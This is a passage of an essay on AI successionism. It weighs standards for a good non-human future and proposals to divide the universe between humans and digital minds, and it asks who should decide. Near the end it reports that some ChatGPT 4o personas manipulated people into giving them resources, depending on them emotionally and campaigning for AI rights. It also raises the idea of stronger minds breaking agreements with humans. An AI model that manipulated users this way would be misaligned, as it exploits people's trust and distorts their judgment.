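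Her view doesn't require us to decide which parts of human nature are essential. It also explains what may be wrong with Huxley's World State, whose citizens have human bodies but can only be the people the State designed. The uploads do well by this standard if they can still change their minds and their society. The merged mind probably does badly, because a mind that already feels perfect has little reason to become anything new.

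If there is no blueprint, though, it is hard to see why people shouldn't turn themselves into uploads or a merged mind. Vallor's standard can allow uploading. It can also be used to object to merging, because nobody would make another choice afterwards, much as we might object to people voting to abolish elections. But some choices that rule out others are reasonable, such as having a child, so the objection has to depend on how much a choice rules out.

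In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a letter of Church teaching) on "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". He signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter about workers in the industrial age. The date suggests that Leo XIV sees AI as an upheaval on a similar scale.

Catholic teaching holds that God made every human being in his image, and that this gives each person a dignity that doesn't depend on what they can do. It also holds that a person is body and soul together, so a copy of somebody's brain would not be that person. By this standard, both test cases have lost something irreplaceable. The uploads could still have worth if they were conscious, since Catholic theology already includes persons who aren't human, such as angels.

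An atheist can learn something from this view without accepting its theology. Any standard of worthiness for a successor invites a comparison of abilities, and a clever machine would outperform a newborn baby or a man with dementia. If dignity doesn't depend on ability, that comparison is irrelevant. But anyone who wants to keep this idea without God has to explain why all humans have dignity and no machine could. The answer "because they are human" brings back the argument about speciesism.

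| Standard | What a future must keep | Uploads who write poems | Blissful merged mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoel | Lives that Shakespeare's plays could still be about | Pass | Fails |
| Alexander | Conscious individuals with art and curiosity, and no takeover by force | Pass | Passes on consciousness and force only |
| Yudkowsky | Human values, in detail | Pass, unless they edit their values | Fails if its bliss never varies |
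| Faggella | Consciousness and growing abilities | Pass if they keep developing | Passes if it keeps developing |
| Rees | Consciousness | Pass | Passes |
| Hanson | Features inherited from us, and the ability to spread | Pass | Inherits a lot but may not spread |
| Vallor | Beings who can still choose what to become | Pass | Probably fails |
| Catholic teaching | Human persons, body and soul | Fail | Fails |

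A good non-human future seems to need conscious beings who have each other, and who are kind enough for that to be a good thing. The poems themselves matter less, though art may follow if these beings have something to tell one another. If the merged mind started writing excellent verse, it would still have no readers, no friends and nobody to disagree with, and most of its failures come from being alone. If the uploads gave up poetry for football, Hoel and Alexander might be disappointed, but the uploads would still have families, rivalries and jokes, and many people would think their future nearly as good as before. That fits the evidence from Afterlives, where participants cared most about being there for the people they loved.

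### Replacement by our own descendants

The merged mind consists entirely of former humans, which suggests that human ancestry is not enough to make a future good. People who object to AI successors sometimes assume that posthumans of human origin would be fine. Torres argues that many powerful people in technology reject AI successionism but still want posthumans to replace our species, and that journalists who write only about the successionists miss this.

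Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is the clearest example of how mixed the evidence is. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes a 2017 post in which he wrote that we will be the first species to design its own descendants. He wrote that humans could either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence (a bootloader is the small program that starts up a computer) and then fade away, or merge with it. He has also said that he would love to have his brain uploaded. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* reports a more recent tweet saying that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not to replace them. The post and the tweet are compatible if he thinks that a person who has merged with digital intelligence is still a person.

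The case against Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is much weaker. Torres quotes him as writing that uploads might someday help humanity "transcend its physical limitations", but Amodei also says that uploads carry risks. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out. Yudkowsky is a more interesting example because he has argued so much against careless successors. Torres reports that Yudkowsky's ideal future contains digital beings in vast simulations, and that he has wondered aloud whether humans are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around. Someone can believe that human values must survive in detail but care much less whether human bodies do.

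Alexander doubts that merging with AI would help us much. People have never merged with their swords, cars or laptops, although surgeons could have implanted a few of these. He points to chess, where for about ten years teams of a grandmaster and a computer could beat a computer alone, but now the human adds nothing. He expects that by the time people can merge with AI, the human part will likewise only slow things down.

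Uploads might merge with each other more easily. The Nation suggests that they could share memories and personality traits at a click, until the boundaries between them weakened and they all became one hive mind. If so, the first test case could slowly turn into the second. Hoel describes how this might happen to brains. After surgeons cut the nerves joining the two halves of a patient's brain to treat severe epilepsy, the patient sometimes behaved as though they had two streams of consciousness. So if someone connected two people's brains with more and more bandwidth, their two streams might become one at some point, and neither person would necessarily notice when.

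People may merge their minds gradually, without any single step seeming alarming. A couple might begin by sharing the memory of a holiday, then share every memory, and later find it inconvenient to have separate opinions. People who want to live as uploads but not as part of a merged mind would need some way to stop partway or turn back. For example, everyone who joins could leave behind a separate copy of themselves, which could wake up after a year and decide whether it still wanted to follow.

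## Could human and non-human futures exist together, and who should decide?

People who want the future to stay human and people who would welcome uploads or worthy successors may not have to fight, because the universe is large enough that each side could have its own part. *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts a "humanity forever" view with the worthy-successor view and suggests that people who hold them might be able to trade. *Convergence and Compromise*, from the research group Forethought, argues that the most likely route to a mostly great future is partial moral agreement followed by some kind of trade or compromise.

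### Dividing the universe

In an online argument about successionism, one commenter proposed dividing the universe. People with ordinary human concerns would keep everything within 1 billion light years of Earth. People with grander and stranger moral ambitions would get the rest, out to 45 billion light years.

The volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, so humans would get 1 part in 45³, or about 1/91,000, of the observable universe, which has a radius of roughly 45 billion light years. Their share of the part we can reach would be larger. Most of the observable universe is out of reach because space is expanding faster and faster, and even light that left Earth today would never catch up with the most distant galaxies. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), Toby Ord, who devised the reversal test with Bostrom, puts the radius of the reachable region at 16.5 billion light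 years and estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies. Since 16.5³ is about 4,492, humans would get 1/4,492 of it, or roughly 4.5 million galaxies.

Spacecraft slower than light would reach proportionally less far, which changes the sum again:

| Top speed | Radius of the reachable region (billion light years) | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of light | 16.5 | 0.022% |
| Half the speed of light | 8.25 | 0.18% |
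| A tenth of the speed of light | 1.65 | 22% |
| About 6% of the speed of light | 1 | Everything |

At the bottom of the table the other side gets nothing at all. It would be safer to agree on shares than on a distance, because nobody knows how fast the ships will be. (All these figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, stays constant. Ord warns that the limits might not hold if it doesn't.)

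Ordinary people may not want 4.5 million galaxies. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered a future in which nearly everything becomes "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, while humans keep a preserve such as the Milky Way. The Milky Way alone has about twelve stars for each person now alive. Ord notes that flesh-and-blood humans would find travel between galaxies particularly difficult. The outer parts of a human region might therefore serve mainly as a buffer.

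The trade is still risky, though, because the minds that will settle distant galaxies will probably be built on Earth. A woman who mostly wants her grandchildren to grow up safely loses nothing by giving up a galaxy 10 billion light years away, but she would be accepting a risk to everything she cares about in exchange for a promise that she can keep what she already has. She could reasonably ask for more, or insist that nobody builds these minds until it is safe.

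### Why some minds might gain more than we do

Shulman and Bostrom arrive at a similar division by asking who would benefit most from resources. Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gets so much more out of everything than we do that a utilitarian would have to sacrifice us all to it. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could be like this, but they prefer the term *super-beneficiary*, meaning a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being.

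The simplest reason to favour digital minds over humans is energy use. The energy needed to keep one human alive for a month might run ten digital minds for a year. The same energy would then support 120 months of digital life instead of one month of human life, leaving aside any difference in how happy those months are.

Running a digital mind faster takes more hardware, so it doesn't produce more life from the same resources. But a rich digital mind could pay to run faster and gain a thousand extra years of experience, which a human billionaire can't buy. It could go on benefiting from wealth long after a human had run out of useful things to spend it on.

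Some philosophers think that a life goes well if the person gets what they want. If they are right, engineers could create minds with good lives by giving them wishes that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a wish for at least fourteen stars to exist. Stricter versions of this theory exclude silly wishes, but engineers could instead give the minds respectable ones, such as wishes for love and achievement, and let the minds satisfy them in virtual reality.

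Shulman and Bostrom also think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized brains were the best at producing welfare. If, as minds get bigger, welfare grows more slowly than the resources they need, huge numbers of tiny minds would do better. If it grows faster, a few giant minds would. Much of the human brain also does work that seems to add little to moral status, such as processing sharp images, since people who can't see matter just as much as people who can.

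These claims depend on different theories of well-being, and some may be wrong, but a single correct one might be enough to produce super-beneficiaries. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the argument conflates one mind that outweighs a human with a crowd of minds that does so because there are many of them. The difference matters for policy because limits on copying would address the crowd, but not a single mind that gained a million times as much from a unit of electricity as a person does.

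The 99.99% compromise that AI Frontiers likened to a terrarium comes from Shulman and Bostrom's comparison of three ways of dividing all resources. The scores below are percentages of the best result by each standard. The scores for the mixed policy are Shulman and Bostrom's, and the zeros are simplifications.

| Policy | Score for a total utilitarian | Score for ordinary humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans get everything | Close to 0 | 100 |
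| Super-beneficiaries get everything | 100 | 0 |
| Super-beneficiaries get 99.99%, humans get 0.01% | About 99.99 | 90 or more |

A rough calculation supports the figure of 90, though it looks like a guess. Suppose people gain equally from each tenfold increase in their resources. By Ord's figures, humanity now uses about 12 trillion watts, and the stars in the reachable universe give out about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, which is 33.5 tenfold increases away. Settling for 0.01% of that starlight means giving up four of those increases, which leaves 29.5, or 88% of the total.

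Each side should therefore prefer the mixed policy to a fight, unless it is very confident of winning. With these scores, humans should refuse the mixed policy only if they are more than 90% sure of getting everything, and utilitarians only if they are more than 99.99% sure.

The bargain works only because most people's wants level off as they get more resources, while a total utilitarian's don't. Hoel, who hopes humans will colonise the galaxy, might think that every extra world of human families is as good as the last. For someone with that view, 0.01% of the resources is worth only 0.01% as much as all of them, which leaves much less room for a bargain.

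### Keeping the agreement

Nobody on Earth could police such a division. Ord calculates that nothing sent beyond half the reachable radius, nor any signal from it, could ever return. A sphere with half the radius has an eighth of the volume, so settlers in seven-eighths of the reachable universe could never report back. They would have to take the rules with them and follow them unsupervised.

The same physics protects humans, because settlers who had gone that far couldn't come back to attack. After about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will cut off our group of about 55 galaxies from all the others, and the agreement will no longer need enforcing. But by then the human region will have split into parts that can never contact each other again. Ord adds that a civilisation's values could drift so far that we might say a new civilisation had replaced it. A region reserved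 for humans could therefore lose human values even if no outsider ever entered it.

The dangerous period comes much earlier, while everybody still lives in one solar system. Humans hold the power now, but they would probably hold less after creating minds that think faster and outnumber them. The stronger side might then see no reason to honour the agreement. Shulman and Bostrom think this problem is harder than describing a good compromise. They suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold the agreement and will design their successors to want the same.

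That would mean engineering one side's consent. Most people would be disturbed by a plan to alter embryos so that children grew up loyal to their grandparents' property rights. Shulman and Bostrom see two differences. Programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, since it has no natural ones. And an engineered child might have deeper wishes that the loyalty suppresses, whereas a digital mind might have no such conflict. The first point is a good one, but the second is less reassuring, because it would equally excuse Huxley's World State.

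Fast copying would strain the agreement even if everyone were loyal. If a country paid each resident $20,000 a year from a fixed fund and then gained a thousand digital residents for every human, an equal share would fall to about $20. That might keep a digital mind running but wouldn't feed a person for long. Paying humans more would look like discrimination. Shulman and Bostrom ask what we would do if humans could copy themselves too. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely limit births, perhaps by requiring parents to set aside money for each child's upkeep first. If people could duplicate themselves before an election, the duplicates might have to share one vote. Rules like these could apply to humans and digital minds alike.

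No division of space will satisfy people who care about what happens in places they will never visit. A vegan with a galaxy to herself would still object to factory farms in the next one. People who think that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering would worry most about the outer region, because it has the most room for suffering. Digital minds might be appalled by how humans treat animals in our region. Offering either side more galaxies doesn't resolve these objections, and may make room for larger factory farms.

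Shulman and Bostrom would therefore include measures against the efficient mass production of misery, even if they leave humans somewhat worse off. A decent agreement seems to need at least this much. Such measures also mean that the two regions can't be entirely independent of each other.

The agreement may not suit those born after it is signed. A girl in the human region might want to become an upload, and a mind designed for bliss might prefer to read novels. A right to move between regions would help both, at least until the distances became too great.

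### Whose preferences count?

Polls suggest that most people alive now want humans in charge, though they are a tiny fraction of everyone the decision could affect. Future humans will have wishes too, but these will depend partly on how we bring them up. This problem is much worse with digital minds, because engineers could choose their wishes outright.

We can't decide which minds to create by counting the wishes of all future minds equally, because those wishes depend on which minds we create. A company that wanted AI to rule could plan a trillion minds that wanted the same, and its opponents could plan two trillion that wanted humans to rule. The result would depend only on which side had more hardware.

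We could instead ignore anyone who doesn't yet exist. A mind that nobody ever makes has no wishes for us to frustrate, and on Narveson's view we have no duty to make it. Shulman and Bostrom cite the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who goes further and thinks humans have a moral reason not to create beings with much greater claims than ours, because we might then owe them nearly everything. But a strict version of this approach has the unwelcome consequence that we would have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, because climate policy affects who meets whom and so which children are born.

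A milder version gives existing people extra weight without absolute priority. Another version holds that we needn't create happy minds but must avoid creating miserable ones. Combining the two seems sensible. Minds that don't yet exist would get no vote on whether we create them, but their interests would limit what we may build. Those interests are easier to predict than their wishes, because almost any mind that can suffer would be better off without constant agony.

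Humans may not be entitled to decide alone what happens to distant galaxies. In *AI creation and the cosmic host*, Bostrom argues that human civilisation is probably not alone, and that a "cosmic host" of more powerful beings may already have preferences and agreements that dominate on the largest scale. If so, insisting that human norms prevail at any cost might be arrogant and unwise. But nobody knows what such a host would want, so it is hard to see what we should do differently.

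### Should people alive today have a veto?

Most of *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, is about why successionist ideas spread. He thinks that people who build AI while believing it could be catastrophic are under psychological strain, and that seeing human replacement as good or inevitable relieves the strain by letting them be the heroes. This is plausible, but a comforting belief can still be true. Kulveit argues against successionism separately, in an appendix that gives several reasons for refusing to hand over the future now.

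His argument there is mainly about legitimacy. Most people want their children to inherit the future, so anyone who wanted to replace humanity would probably have to use force or trickery. We also understand consciousness and value too poorly to risk destroying them for good. He adds that present humans have no right to decide this for everyone who might come later, or to betray the generations who struggled to get us here. If humanity ever hands over to something else, it should first become much wiser, individually and collectively.

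The appeal to past sacrifices is the weakest part of the argument, because our ancestors mostly made sacrifices for their own children and villages, and many of them would have been horrified by what we did with what they left us. The point about future people is stronger, but it also counts against a *permanent* ban on successors, since that would make the decision for future people too.

Some opponents of successionism argue more bluntly that people may protect themselves and their lineage without having to prove that this makes the universe better, just as a mother may protect her son without proving it. This is close to Williams's loyalty to humans, and it is hard to fault as a right of self-defence. But if having a lineage is enough, a digital mind could claim the same right for its copies. The argument justifies keeping a place for humans in the future, but not giving them all of it,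 so it supports dividing the future with non-humans more than banning them.

The standard objection to any veto is that earlier generations would have misused it. Europeans in 1600 would probably have vetoed religious freedom, votes for women and legal homosexuality. If their veto had bound us, we would lack much that we now value, and our own veto might look just as foolish in 2400.

One good reply is that our approval of past changes is partly a product of those changes, like the contentment of Huxley's citizens, so it can't prove that every change our ancestors would have hated was an improvement. Another is that people who say they trust the future's values tend to imagine values slightly more enlightened than their own, and seldom a society that has come to approve of slavery again.

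The other reply is that those changes happened because later generations chose them. A veto held by the dead would have prevented that, but the living can drop their own veto if they change their minds. Each generation could decide only whether to hand over control in its own time. If it refused, the next would still be free to decide differently, but handing over control may be irreversible. Waiting would also lose very little of the reachable universe, which Ord estimates shrinks by about one part in 5 billion a year. A century's delay would lose one part in 50 million, all of it at the far edge that humans would be giving up anyway. It would matter much more if people died for want of a cure in the meantime, though a veto on replacing humanity needn't delay medicine.

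Society would still have to decide who holds the veto. If any one person could block a handover, it would never happen, and if a bare majority could approve one, nearly half of humanity might lose everything against their will. People could reasonably decide for themselves whether to upload, while a decision to end human control would need overwhelming support over several generations. The historical comparison is also awkward, because slaves or women, had anyone asked them, might have voted for many of the past changes that "people" would have vetoed. If conscious digital minds already exist when the vote takes place, restricting it to humans will start to look like restricting it to landowners.

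Adding them brings back the problem of manufactured votes, which may affect human votes too. Kulveit notes that some personas of ChatGPT 4o, an older chatbot, persuaded people to give them resources, depend on them emotionally and campaign for AI rights. He expects manipulation to become more skilful, and warns against mistaking progress in persuasion for progress in moral philosophy. A referendum on AI successors would mean little if most voters had spent the previous ten years taking advice from those AIs.
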